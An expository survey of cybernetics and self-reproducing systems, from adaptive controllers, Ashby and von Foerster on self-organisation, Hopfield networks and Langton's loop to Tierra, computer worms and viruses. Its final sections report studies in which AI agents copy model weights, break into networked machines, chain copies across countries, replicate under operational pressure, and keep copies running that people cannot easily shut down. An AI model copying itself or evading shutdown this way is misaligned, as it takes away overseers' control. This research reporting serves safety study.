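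A dead zone stops adaptation while the deviation is small. If the gain changes only when *x* is larger than 0.2, the gain stops changing at 6, where the disturbance alone produces a deviation of 0.2. With a dead zone of 0.05, the gain would have to reach 21 to stop changing, and the loop would fail before then. The designer therefore needs to know how large the disturbance can be.

Slower adaptation gives people more time to notice a problem. With *g* = 0.01 instead of 1, the gain takes about 26 hours, rather than 15 minutes, to reach the limit. But the controller also takes longer to bring an unstable machine under control. Even without a disturbance or delay, a deviation that starts at 1 grows to 10 before it shrinks, compared with 1.41 when *g* = 1.

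The guarantees also require the controller to push in the right direction. If someone connects it backwards, the deviation grows at the rate (*a* + *k*)*x*, and raising the gain speeds this up. A homeostat could recover from that fault by trying other settings, but the adaptive controller cannot, because its rule only raises *k*. The proof also depends on *a* staying constant and the push having no maximum. With *a* = 1 and a maximum push of 2, no gain can bring back a deviation larger than 2. Dydek and colleagues' redesigned X-15 controller excludes the error caused by known limits of this kind from its adaptation.

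*Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, describes finding useful stability margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem. It solves the problem for a class of linear machines whose dynamics stay constant and whose full state the controller can measure. In all these proofs, the designer fixes the adaptation rule in advance and only its numbers change, so the proofs do not apply to AI systems that rewrite the rule itself.

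## Self-organisation

Ashby (1962) argued in *Principles of the self-organizing system* that no machine reorganises itself in the strict sense, although the homeostat seemed to.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi sets out the argument in the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Ashby defined a machine's organisation as the rule that takes each present state to the next. A machine that organised itself would have to change this rule, which leaves two possibilities:

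- The rule depends on the machine's own state. Then, as with the heating controller's gain *K*, a single larger rule covers the changes and itself stays the same.
- The rule depends on an input from outside. It can then change, but something else has changed it. If the source of the input counts as part of the machine, the enlarged machine again has one fixed rule.

Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes Ashby's conclusion that a machine S can only appear to organise itself, and only when coupled to another machine x. In the homeostat, S is the magnets with their connections and x is the switches. Ashby rejected the idea of self-organisation as a machine changing by itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one. He accepted a weaker sense of the term, in which separate parts become joined, and called it "perfectly straightforward".

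According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), Ashby coined the term in 1947 to show that a strictly deterministic machine could change its own organisation. In the machines his 1947 paper describes, some variables jump from one fixed value to another as the rest vary. The machine's rule appears to change only to an observer who doesn't follow the variables that jump.

Ashby's argument is valid, but it depends on defining organisation as the complete rule. Under that definition, nothing that obeys fixed laws can change its organisation, and that includes an embryo. Shalizi doubts that most people mean this, and in *Self-Organization* (1997) calls a thing self-organising if, left to itself, it tends to become more organised. The argument is still useful for analysing a machine that seems to improve itself, because some part of the machine must stay fixed while the rest changes.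 In the homeostat, the fixed part includes the limits that define a good setting.

### Kampis on self-amendment

Kampis similarly argued in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment* (1995) that an ordinary program cannot change how the processor chip works, however much of its own code it rewrites. He concluded that complete self-modification is impossible wherever machine and program are separate, and looked to biology for systems in which they are not.

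The example is the virus ΦX174, in which one stretch of DNA can code for more than one protein. Chemical conditions in the infected cell control where it starts reading, which determines the protein it makes. Kampis calls this way of reading a "reading frame". A Turing machine always reads its tape in the same way, but new molecules in a cell can change how the cell reads the old ones, and so which molecules it makes next. The result resembles a game of Nomic without players, in which the rules apply themselves and produce new rules. Since a molecule may act differently in every new chemical setting, Kampis held that nobody could define all these rules in advance and that the process need not be algorithmic.

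Kampis anticipated the objection that a universal computer with one fixed rule can run any self-changing program. A larger machine can include any new reading frame that someone names, but the cell can then shift to yet another, so a bounded set of frames can never cover an unbounded one.

This answer fails because a fixed rule can generate an unbounded set. The rule "add 1" produces endlessly many numbers without anyone listing them first. Similarly, a program that simulated the cell atom by atom would not need a list of reading frames, because new ones would arise in the simulation as they do in the cell. To show that the process is not algorithmic, Kampis would have to show that the laws of chemistry cannot be computed, and endless variety is not evidence of that. The argument works better as advice to modellers, because a model that starts from a fixed list of molecules leaves out every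 new kind that the cell makes.

### Von Foerster's measure of order

In 1959, the physicist Heinz von Foerster told a conference on self-organising systems, "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" The talk appeared in print in 1960 and again as the first chapter of his collection *Understanding Understanding* (2003).

The proof uses the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system never falls. If a self-organising system shares a sealed box with its surroundings and becomes more ordered, its entropy falls, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. The contents of the box as a whole therefore become no more ordered, and usually less. A system sealed off by itself cannot become more ordered either, because the law then applies to the system alone. Von Foerster still kept the term "self-organising system", provided that the system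 is in close contact with an environment from which it can take energy and order.

To measure order, von Foerster borrowed a formula from Shannon:

*R* = 1 − *H*/*H*max.

Here *H* is the entropy of the system's arrangement, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and *H*max is the highest entropy possible with the same parts. *R* is 0 in complete disorder and 1 when the arrangement is certain. A system organises itself if *R* rises.

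Suppose four flats each have a heater that is on half the time, independently of the others. All 16 combinations are equally likely, so *H* and *H*max are both 4 bits and *R* is 0. If the heaters start taking turns, with exactly one on at any moment, only four combinations remain, so *H* falls to 2 bits and *R* rises to 0.5.

The measure does not reflect whether the order is useful. If all four heaters switch on and off together, only two combinations remain and *R* is 0.75. This arrangement overloads the building's supply, yet it scores higher than taking turns.

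*R* can also rise because *H*max rises. If the building gains four spare heaters that nobody switches on, *H* stays at 2 bits while *H*max grows from 4 to 8, so *R* goes from 0.5 to 0.75 although the first four heaters behave as before. Von Foerster accepted such growth as self-organisation if the added parts fit in so well that *H* does not increase. Pouring sand into a bucket would not normally qualify, because the grains land anywhere. In a 1961 handout quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, Ashby counted only a fall in *H*, arguing that *H*max can rise only if someone redefines the system.

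Von Foerster's best-known idea is "order from noise". He illustrated it with a box of small cubes that have magnets on their faces. Half have north poles facing outwards on all six sides, and the other half have one south pole and five norths. Shaking the box supplies energy but no instructions. The cubes knock about until nearly all have paired up, and the magnets hold the pairs together. By von Foerster's formula, *R*, his measure of order, rises from 0 to 1/log₂(*en*), where *n* is the number of cubes per unit of volume and *e* is about 2.718. For *n* = 100 this is only 0.12. Von Foerster expected cubes with three north faces meeting at one corner and three south faces meeting at the opposite corner to build something far more elaborate.

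The order comes from the magnets, which somebody glued on in this example. Shaking alone does not favour any arrangement. Von Foerster admitted that the example was almost trivial once the audience knew the trick.

### How the description changes the answer

*H* depends on what an observer chooses to record. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen give the example of a simulated flock whose members start out scattered and motionless. As they gather, their positions become more predictable and their speeds less so. The flock therefore organises itself when measured by position but disorganises itself when measured by speed.

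The same can happen with a single set of states. Suppose a system has four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, which later change to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy rises from 1.72 to 1.97 bits. An observer who records only the letter sees entropy fall slightly, from 1 to 0.97 bits, while one who records only the number sees it rise from 0.72 to 1. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of looking at systems rather than a kind of system.

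That goes too far, because some descriptions are better than others. They themselves suggest choosing the one that makes the system's next state easiest to predict, and once that choice is made, whether entropy falls is a matter of fact. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* describes Shalizi's alternative measure, statistical complexity, which is the least information needed to specify the state of the system's causal structure. Four heaters that are always off score 0, although their *R* is 1. Four heaters in strict rotation score 2 bits, because predicting them requires knowing where they are in the rotation.

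When water freezes, its molecules settle into place and give off heat to the surroundings. *R* rises, so the ice organises itself by von Foerster's definition. It also meets the stricter definition, in which order must come from the parts and not from outside, because nobody supplied a plan. Ice has no representation of itself, so self-organisation need not involve self-reference.

A thermostat passes only the first test. If a room was equally likely to be at any whole number of degrees from 5 to 20, and a thermostat now keeps it at 19 or 20, the entropy falls from 4 bits to 1 and *R* rises to 0.75. The thermostat is still not self-organising, because a person chose the target of 20 degrees.

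The neural network is a mixed case. Its weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network can recognise a cat. The people who label the pictures decide what counts as a cat, but they don't choose which unit should respond to whiskers. In Ashby's terms, the network is S, and the training program with its data is x. Entropy is of little help here unless the observer picks the right level of description. Networks trained from different random starts can end up with very different weights but give nearly the same answers, so order may be obvious in their behaviour but very hard to see in a list of their weights.

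### From random connections to stored patterns

Self-organisation has been linked to learning for nearly as long as the term has existed. The term appeared in the title of Ashby's 1947 paper, although Principia Cybernetica Web's *SELF-ORGANIZING SYSTEM* credits its first use to Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark of Lincoln Laboratory, in 1954. Farley and Clark's *Simulation of Self-Organizing Systems by Digital Computer* described one of the first neural networks to run on a computer. Its units were connected at random, and each fired when its total input passed a threshold. A separate routine strengthened or weakened the connections depending on whether the output had moved in the desired direction, and the network gradually learned to respond differently to two kinds of input. Farley and Clark had chosen the task and written the routine, so this too was a machine S coupled to an x.

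In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield removed the trial and error. A Hopfield network stores patterns in its connections and recalls a whole pattern from a damaged one. In the version whose units are either +1 or −1, the network stores a single pattern *p* by giving units *i* and *j* a connection of strength *w*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. The connection is positive if the two units are equal in the pattern and negative if they are opposite. To recall it, the network updates one unit at a time. The unit adds up the states of the others, each multiplied by its connection to that unit, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. If the total is zero, the unit stays as it is.

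Hopfield showed that every such change lowers a quantity called the energy,

*E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ,

where *s*ᵢ is the state of unit *i* and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose five units store the pattern + + − − +, and the network starts from − + + − +, with the first and third units wrong. Four of the ten pairs agree with their connections and six do not, so *E* is 2.

1. The first unit's total is 2, so it changes to +1. Now six pairs agree, and *E* is −2.
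2. The third unit's total is −4, so it changes to −1. All ten pairs agree, and *E* is −10.

No unit changes after that. In general, each flip lowers the energy by twice the size of the unit's total, because a unit that flips always takes the sign of its total. Since there are finitely many states, the energy must eventually stop falling.

The network has no record of which pattern the user wanted. If it starts with three units wrong instead of two, it settles on the pattern's reverse, − − + + −, which has the same energy. Of the 32 possible starting states, 16 lead to the pattern and 16 to its reverse. If all starts are equally likely, *H* falls from 5 bits to 1, and *R* rises from 0 to 0.8. The network loses 4 bits of information about where it began, and a physical machine must release the corresponding heat, which is von Foerster's point about the environment.

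A network stores several patterns by adding together the connection strengths for each one, so the patterns interfere with one another. Hopfield found that recall became unreliable beyond about 15 patterns for every 100 units.

Ashby claimed that every determinate machine goes to equilibrium and in doing so selects some states over others. A Hopfield network does this, but only because the connection from *i* to *j* equals the one from *j* to *i*. If one unit copies a second while the second takes the opposite of the first, the two never settle. Shalizi makes the same objection to Ashby with examples from physics, and suggests replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor", a set of states, possibly a cycle, that a system approaches and then stays within.

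### Cells that grow a shape

Gács's automata, described under self-correction, repair themselves by a rule that took great ingenuity to design. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues had a computer learn a rule instead. Their automaton starts from a single live cell on a grid and grows into a small picture, such as a lizard. No cell has access to its own position or to the picture.

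Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour and one its opacity, which also shows whether it is alive. The other 12 have no fixed meaning, and cells can use them as signals. A step goes as follows:

1. The cell takes its own 16 numbers and measures how each of them changes across its neighbourhood from left to right and from top to bottom. This gives 48 numbers.
2. A small neural network, the same one for every cell, turns the 48 numbers into 16 changes.
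3. With probability one half, the cell adds the changes to its numbers. Otherwise it waits, so the cells need no common clock.
4. If neither the cell nor any of its eight neighbours has an opacity above 0.1, all its numbers return to zero.

To train the network, the researchers let the cells run for 64 to 96 steps, compared the result with the target picture, and traced the error back through every step to adjust the weights. The cells learned to grow the lizard, but when they ran for longer than they had in training, many of the pictures either faded away or kept growing until the lizard was unrecognisable. Training had not penalised this, because the researchers never compared the picture with the target after step 96.

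The researchers fixed this by starting training from old pictures as well as new ones. They kept a pool of 1,024 grids, drew a few at a time, ran them for more steps, corrected the rule and put the resulting grids back. A lizard in the pool therefore had to remain a lizard over many rounds. They also replaced the worst grid in each draw with a fresh single cell, so that the rule could still grow a lizard from scratch. This training made the picture an attractor, though there was no energy function to prove it.

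When the researchers cut pieces out of the lasting pictures, some rules regrew the missing part, but others produced runaway growth. The researchers then added damage to the training by erasing random circles from some of the best grids in each draw. The resulting rules could regrow large missing parts, much as a Hopfield network restores a damaged pattern. Unlike Gács's proof, this evidence covers only the kinds of damage the researchers tried.

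The cells organise growth and repair among themselves, but the picture they grow is specified from outside. A target of 40 by 40 pixels with four numbers each contains 6,400 numbers, and the cells' shared network has about 8,000 weights, so the network has ample room to encode the picture.

Later work has made such rules easier to read. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cells' decimal numbers with bits, and the neural network with a trained circuit of logic gates that an engineer can inspect one by one. One circuit learned the exact rule of the Game of Life, a famous cellular automaton, and another learned to draw a chequerboard and repair it after damage.

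Other researchers train automata without a target picture. In *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata* (2025), from Sakana AI, several automata compete for territory on a shared grid, and each keeps adjusting its own weights during the competition. Nobody designs the shapes that appear, but the training method and the reward for holding territory stay fixed, as Ashby's argument requires.

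## Self-reproduction

A machine tool is usually more complicated than anything it makes. Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations some of their descendants have become far more complicated. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture from 1948, von Neumann outlined a machine that could reproduce in this way.

### Von Neumann's constructor

The machine floats in a reservoir with a large supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. It has three components:

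- The constructor *A* reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts.
- The copier *B* makes a copy of any description.
- The controller *C* starts *A* and *B* at the right times and releases the finished product.

A description is itself a chain of parts, which serves the same purpose as a punched tape. Given a description of some machine *X*, the three components work as follows:

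1. *C* starts *A*, which follows the description and builds *X*.
2. *C* starts *B*, which copies the description.
3. *C* puts the copy into *X* and sets *X* loose.

If *X* is *A* + *B* + *C*, the result is a second *A* + *B* + *C* with its own copy of the description, so it can repeat the process.

This is not circular, because an engineer could design *A*, *B* and *C* completely before writing the description, which covers those three components but not itself. The offspring still gets a description because *B* copies it. As in a quine, the same text serves both as instructions for *A* and as data for *B* to copy.

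Hickinbotham and Stepney explain that von Neumann saw limits to having a machine copy itself by inspecting its own parts, because a complicated machine is hard to read. Its parts connect in all directions, so a copier could lose track of which ones it had already recorded, and probing a working part might activate it. A description is easier to read because its parts form a single line and stay inactive.

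### What the offspring inherits

Suppose the machine has a fourth component *F*, a red lamp, and the description includes it. If someone paints the lamp blue, the offspring still has a red lamp, because *A* builds it from the description. If someone instead changes "red" to "blue" in the description, the parent keeps its red lamp but all its later descendants have blue ones.

A random change to the description of *A*, *B* or *C* usually produces offspring that cannot reproduce. Changes to the description of *F* do not prevent reproduction, so they can accumulate over generations.

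Damage to the parent's body may stop it from reproducing, but later generations inherit its effects only if it alters the description. For example, a faulty copier might write "blue" for "red" in the first offspring's description. That offspring would still have a red lamp and a working copier, since *A* builds both from the original description, but its own offspring would have blue lamps.

Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, five years before biologists worked out the structure of DNA. Cells also use DNA in two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann added that a real gene probably contains only general cues, not a complete description.

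### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann also claimed that machines below a minimum level of "complication" can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build others that are as complicated as themselves or more so. In lectures the following year, he guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts. He never defined complication exactly, but he used the word to mean what a machine can do rather than how intricate it is.

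The constructor shows that a machine can build another as capable as itself. It can also build a more capable one, since *A* + *B* + *C* with a description of *A* + *B* + *C* + *F* produces a machine that also has *F*. But the parent already carried the description of *F*. For the descriptions to become richer over generations, something such as mutation has to change them.

Von Neumann did not prove the other half of the claim, that simpler machines can only build machines simpler than themselves. The minimum also depends on what counts as a part. If the reservoir contained ready-made left and right halves of a machine, a machine that only joined two halves could reproduce. Von Neumann recognised this problem and considered the choice of parts a matter of common sense.

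### Pages, crystals and Rule 90

Under a minimal definition, a system reproduces itself if it constructs another system of the same kind that can do the same. A photocopied page does not meet this definition because the photocopier constructs the copy. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a computer file, which depends on the operating system to copy it.

Crystals are hard to exclude from a definition of self-reproduction, because a small crystal grows in a suitable solution, and a piece that breaks off grows too. Von Neumann accepted that crystals reproduce in a naive sense and suggested also requiring inheritable mutations. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he thought self-replication alone was trivial and was looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution. Even the mutation requirement does not clearly exclude every crystal, because some repeat a fault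 from one layer in the layers that grow on it.

The cellular automaton Rule 90 passes the simple test too easily. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Starting from 11 in a row of 0s, the first step gives 1111 and the second gives 110011, which contains two copies of the original 11.

The rule copies every finite pattern. It adds a cell's two neighbours and replaces 2 with 0. After two steps, a cell is the sum of the starting values two places to its left and two places to its right, because its own starting value is added twice and cancels. By the same argument, after four steps it is the sum of the starting values four places away on each side, after eight steps eight places away, and so on. Once the distance is large enough, the row contains two separate copies of the starting pattern.

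*Fully self-directed replication* (2018) describes a similar rule under which even a photograph of the computer scientist Edward Fredkin replicates. The photograph contains no copying instructions, so the rule alone produces the copies.

Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, proposed a better criterion for self-reproduction. The system itself must direct most of the copying, and it must use its stored information in both the ways von Neumann described, as instructions to follow and as data to copy. Rule 90 patterns and ordinary crystals fail this test. The system need not direct all of the copying, because every reproducing system gets some help from its surroundings. Von Neumann's machine, for example, needs a reservoir of suitable parts.

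### The search for smaller machines

To make the design exact, von Neumann moved it to a cellular automaton whose cells have 29 possible states. He left this version unfinished, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed it. The first working implementation of such a machine, in 1995, used 32 states and took 63 billion steps to copy itself.

Edgar Codd reduced the number of states to eight in 1968. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, points out that using fewer states made the constructor more complex. When Hutton (2010) built Codd's machine in software, after correcting some errors in the design, its body had over 45 million cells and its tape 208 million. Hutton (2011), in *brains versus the exponential*, estimated that the machine would take at least 1,000 years to replicate on the computers of the time.

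Both machines are universal constructors, which can build any machine of a very wide class. Researchers had required this of self-reproducing machines to exclude trivial copying. Langton objected that the requirement would also exclude every living thing, since nobody has shown that any organism is a universal constructor. Dropping it allowed a much smaller self-reproducing machine.

Langton's loop is a square tube of cells with an arm. Eight signals circulate inside it. Six of them each extend the arm by one cell, and the last two turn it left. The loop reproduces as follows:

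1. Where the arm joins the loop, each signal splits in two. One copy continues round the loop and the other goes down the arm.
2. At the end of the arm, the signals act as instructions and build one side and one corner of a new loop.
3. The signals go round four times and so build all four sides. A square needs the instructions for only one side, which is why they fit inside the loop.
4. The arm runs into itself and closes the new loop with a set of signals inside. The two loops separate, and each starts to grow a new arm.

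The loop reproduces in 151 steps. It satisfies Langton's criterion because it copies the signals at the junction and executes them at the end of the arm. A colony grows like a coral reef, with active loops at the edge and empty ones inside, where there is no room left to reproduce.

| Machine | States per cell | Cells | Universal constructor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's design, 1995 version | 32 | 6,329, plus a tape of 145,315 | Yes |
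| Codd's design, Hutton's version | 8 | over 45 million, plus a tape of 208 million | Yes |
| Langton's loop | 8 | 86 | No |
| Byl's loop | 6 | 12 | No |

Langton's machine is smaller than Codd's partly because Langton changed the automaton's rules. Codd's machine needs two signals to extend an arm by one cell, while Langton's needs only one. The rules now do some of what the machine did before, so the number of cells alone does not measure how simple a self-reproducing machine can be.

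The even smaller loop that John Byl designed in 1989 shows that a tiny machine can build a machine as complex as itself, given suitable rules. Wikipedia's *Byl's loop* quotes the opinion that the loop undermines von Neumann's threshold. But these loops build only more loops, and most changes to their instructions break them, so they don't show that tiny machines can lead to more complicated ones. *From Idea to Reality* describes von Neumann's goal as an "evo-maker-replicator", a machine that reproduces, can evolve, and can also make other useful things.

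A cellular automaton that can run any program, including a quine, may still be unable to support self-reproduction beyond trivial copying. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed such an automaton in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. Its programs run on "heads" that move along a row and mark the cells they visit. A head stops permanently if it comes next to another head or reaches a cell that another has marked. A single head can still carry out any computation, but heads cannot pass information to one another, and the researchers prove that this rules out non-trivial self-reproduction. A quine on this automaton could write out its own text but could not produce a second working computer to run it.

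### Evolution among programs

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. It found its own beginning and end, reserved a free stretch of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and started the copy running. When memory filled up, the system removed old programs and those that made many errors. It also changed bits at random, and some of these changes produced new kinds of program.

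Each of these programs copies its own code rather than a separate description of itself, so its offspring can inherit any change to that code. This works because a program, unlike most machines, is already a sequence of symbols that another process can read without running it.

Programs in Tierra could read and run one another's instructions but not overwrite them. Parasites soon appeared, including one with only 45 instructions that had lost its copying routine and could reproduce only by using its neighbours' routines. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by "hyper-parasites". When a parasite tried to use a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite captured the parasite's processor time and used it to copy itself. Ray had not programmed any of these strategies. One later program, with only 22 instructions, could reproduce without a host and copied itself almost six times as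 fast as the original program.

Hickinbotham and Stepney observe that systems of this kind seem to reach a limit to their complexity, and suggest that copying by self-inspection may be the cause. Much of what happened in Tierra has a simpler explanation. Short programs copy faster, and the system rewarded little except copying, so evolution often favoured them. To test whether self-inspection limits complexity, one could give two populations the same tasks and rewards but let only one keep separate descriptions.

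Because Ray wrote the first replicator, Tierra cannot show how replication might begin. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, including ones for copying a byte and repeating a loop. In each round, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each joined pair for a limited number of steps, and split it in two again. A program could overwrite its partner or itself while it ran. The researchers set no goal and gave no reward.

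Little seemed to happen at first, but in about 40% of runs, replicators took over within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected this from a sudden change in how well the whole collection could be compressed, since many copies of one program take little space to describe. Takeovers also happened without random mutation, so the programs' changes to themselves and one another were enough to produce replicators.

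Replicators also arose in other programming languages and on a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s. But none appeared in a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and sometimes jumps to another place in the program. Replicators are possible in that language, but the shortest known ones are much longer than those in the other languages. The experiments show that random code can produce replicators if the language makes copying easy. They are weaker evidence about the origin of life, because the researchers supplied the computer that runs the code. The experiment is easy to repeat, and tosh's *GitHub Repository* describes a 300-line version with programs on a 240 by 135 grid.

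### Worms and viruses

Self-copying programs also run on ordinary computers, where they can get out of control. In *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), John Shoch and Jon Hupp described experiments at a Xerox research centre where about a hundred computers shared a network. A worm was a single computation spread over several idle machines, with one copy of the program on each. If a machine dropped out, the remaining copies found another idle one and loaded the program there. The researchers used worms for jobs such as testing the network.

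One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning machines all over the building had crashed. When people restarted them, the worm reloaded its program and they crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines. If so, the failure spread because each new machine received the damaged program, much as the offspring of von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton inherit a changed description. The researchers stopped every copy of the worm by broadcasting a quit message that they had programmed it to respond to.

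A worm spreads as a standalone program, while a virus inserts itself into other programs. In *Computer Viruses*, the computer scientist Fred Cohen (1984) defined a virus as a program that can change other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Cohen then proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus.

The argument works like the proof of Rice's theorem. If a program *D* could always tell whether a program is a virus, someone could write a program *P* that runs *D* on *P*'s own text. *P* then does nothing if *D* outputs "virus" and infects another program if *D* outputs "not a virus", so *D* is wrong about *P* in both cases.

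The proof shows that every detector misclassifies some program, but not that any one program evades every detector. A second detector could have *P* on its list. David Chess and Steve White's *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) went further and described a virus that changes as it spreads, such that no detector can recognise all its forms without also raising false alarms. A computer can still stop all viruses in Cohen's sense by blocking every program from changing other programs, but this also blocks software updates.

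### AI agents that copy models

Unlike a worm, which repeats the steps its programmer wrote, an AI agent can work out how to copy itself and try something else when a step fails. A working copy of an agent needs the model's weights, the software that runs them, the scaffold, a prompt to start it, and a computer powerful enough to run the model.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open models could copy themselves. The researchers gave each model a scaffold, access to its own files and an instruction to replicate. Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate, running copy in five of ten trials and Qwen2.5 72B in nine of ten. In a 2025 follow-up, the group reported that 11 of 32 systems succeeded. The systems already had access to a suitable computer, so the experiments tested whether they could install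 and start a copy but not whether they could find a computer to run it on.

RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, setting up copies, and keeping them running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks, or 9 of 20 when only the hardest version of each was counted. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of solving it. At that rate, an agent that had to complete four such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about once in 42,000 tries.

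*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the Fudan group's evidence for autonomous replication as weakly positive and RepliBench's as weakly negative. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Fudan researchers tested a short process from start to finish, while RepliBench tested separate pieces of a much longer one.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) combined more of the steps of self-reproduction. Each agent had to break into another computer on a test network, copy a model and its scaffold there, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column below includes them.

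| Agent | Model it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
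| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The highest rate in the table is for Claude Opus 4.6 installing a Qwen model, since Claude has no access to its own weights. The result shows that Claude can carry out the steps of self-reproduction, but the system it installed was a different and less capable one. The two Qwen models did copy themselves, and their copies could attack further machines.

In one demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the third made one in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes and had no human help. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% when that copy attacked a second machine, and 6% for the third copy. With one attempt at each stage, a complete chain of three would succeed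 about once in a thousand tries.

The targets were also easy. Each had one simple weakness and no active defences, and the researchers had provided powerful enough hardware. But the rates rose quickly between releases, from 6% to 81% in nine months for Claude, so figures for particular models soon go out of date.

All these experiments test what agents can do when told to replicate, not whether they would replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boxuan Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure, such as having to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the agent's services to free up resources. An agent in such a test may copy itself because more copies help with the task, without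 having any goal of surviving.

### Keeping a copy running

Copying the files is often the easy part. Anyone can download the Qwen models, and in some of Air and colleagues' runs the agent fetched the weights from a public website instead of transferring them from the first machine. The weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and someone has to pay for that computer.

Suppose the hardware for one copy costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day. A copy that earns $40 a day will eventually run out of money. One that earns $60 a day saves $12 a day, so after four days it can pay for a second copy's first day. The copies then multiply as long as there is enough paid work for all of them.

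An agent could avoid renting computers by taking over other people's, but the number of copies would grow only if each one made more than one successor on average before the owner noticed and shut it down. At a success rate of 9% per attempt, a copy would need at least 12 attempts on average. It would also need enough targets with the right hardware, and most computers cannot run a model of this size.

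RepliBench found that the models it tested could rent computers in simple settings but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that kept running reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes high scores for obtaining computing power and more varied scores on other tasks. It judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time could not combine such abilities over long periods in the real world. Air and colleagues' chain, published three months later, combined several of these abilities in a laboratory for less than three hours. No copy had to earn money or survive an attempt to remove it.

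AI companies have given replication a smaller place in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. One argument for keeping it as a separate threshold is that copies are hard to stop. Shoch and Hupp could stop their worm with one message because every copy was programmed to obey it. If an agent's copies have no such command, or have removed it, people must find and shut down each one.

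## Self-initiated learning

The programs in Tierra improved only when random changes happened to help. A learning system can rely less on chance if it chooses what to learn from. In self-initiated learning, the system chooses its own data, tasks, goal or measure of success, or more than one of these.

The heating controller chooses its data when it picks which heating tests to run in an empty house. It would choose its task if it picked between practising hourly and daily forecasts, and its goal if it decided whether the forecasts should serve comfort or economy. It would choose its measure of success if it also wrote the formula that scores the forecasts.

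In self-initiated learning, a system chooses its own data. This differs from learning without labels, the correct answers that people attach to examples. A language model in its first stage of training needs no labels, but people choose the text. A program that picks a thousand photographs out of a million and asks a person to label them chooses its data but still needs labels. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes ordinary unsupervised learning as analysing data without choosing it.

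### Curiosity and the noisy screen

In 1990 Schmidhuber rewarded a learning system for its prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with large errors would soon improve. This fails for noise, which stays unpredictable. From 1991 Schmidhuber rewarded the predictor's improvement instead, and the 2008 paper expresses this as progress in compressing the agent's history:

*r* = *C*(*p*old, *h*) − *C*(*p*new, *h*).

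Here *h* is everything the agent has observed so far, and *p*old and *p*new are its compression programs before and after a round of learning. *C* is the number of bits each program needs to reproduce *h*. Good prediction allows good compression, because an event the agent expected with probability *q* takes log₂(1/*q*) bits to record. A fair coin toss takes 1 bit, while an event predicted with 99% confidence takes about 0.014 bits.

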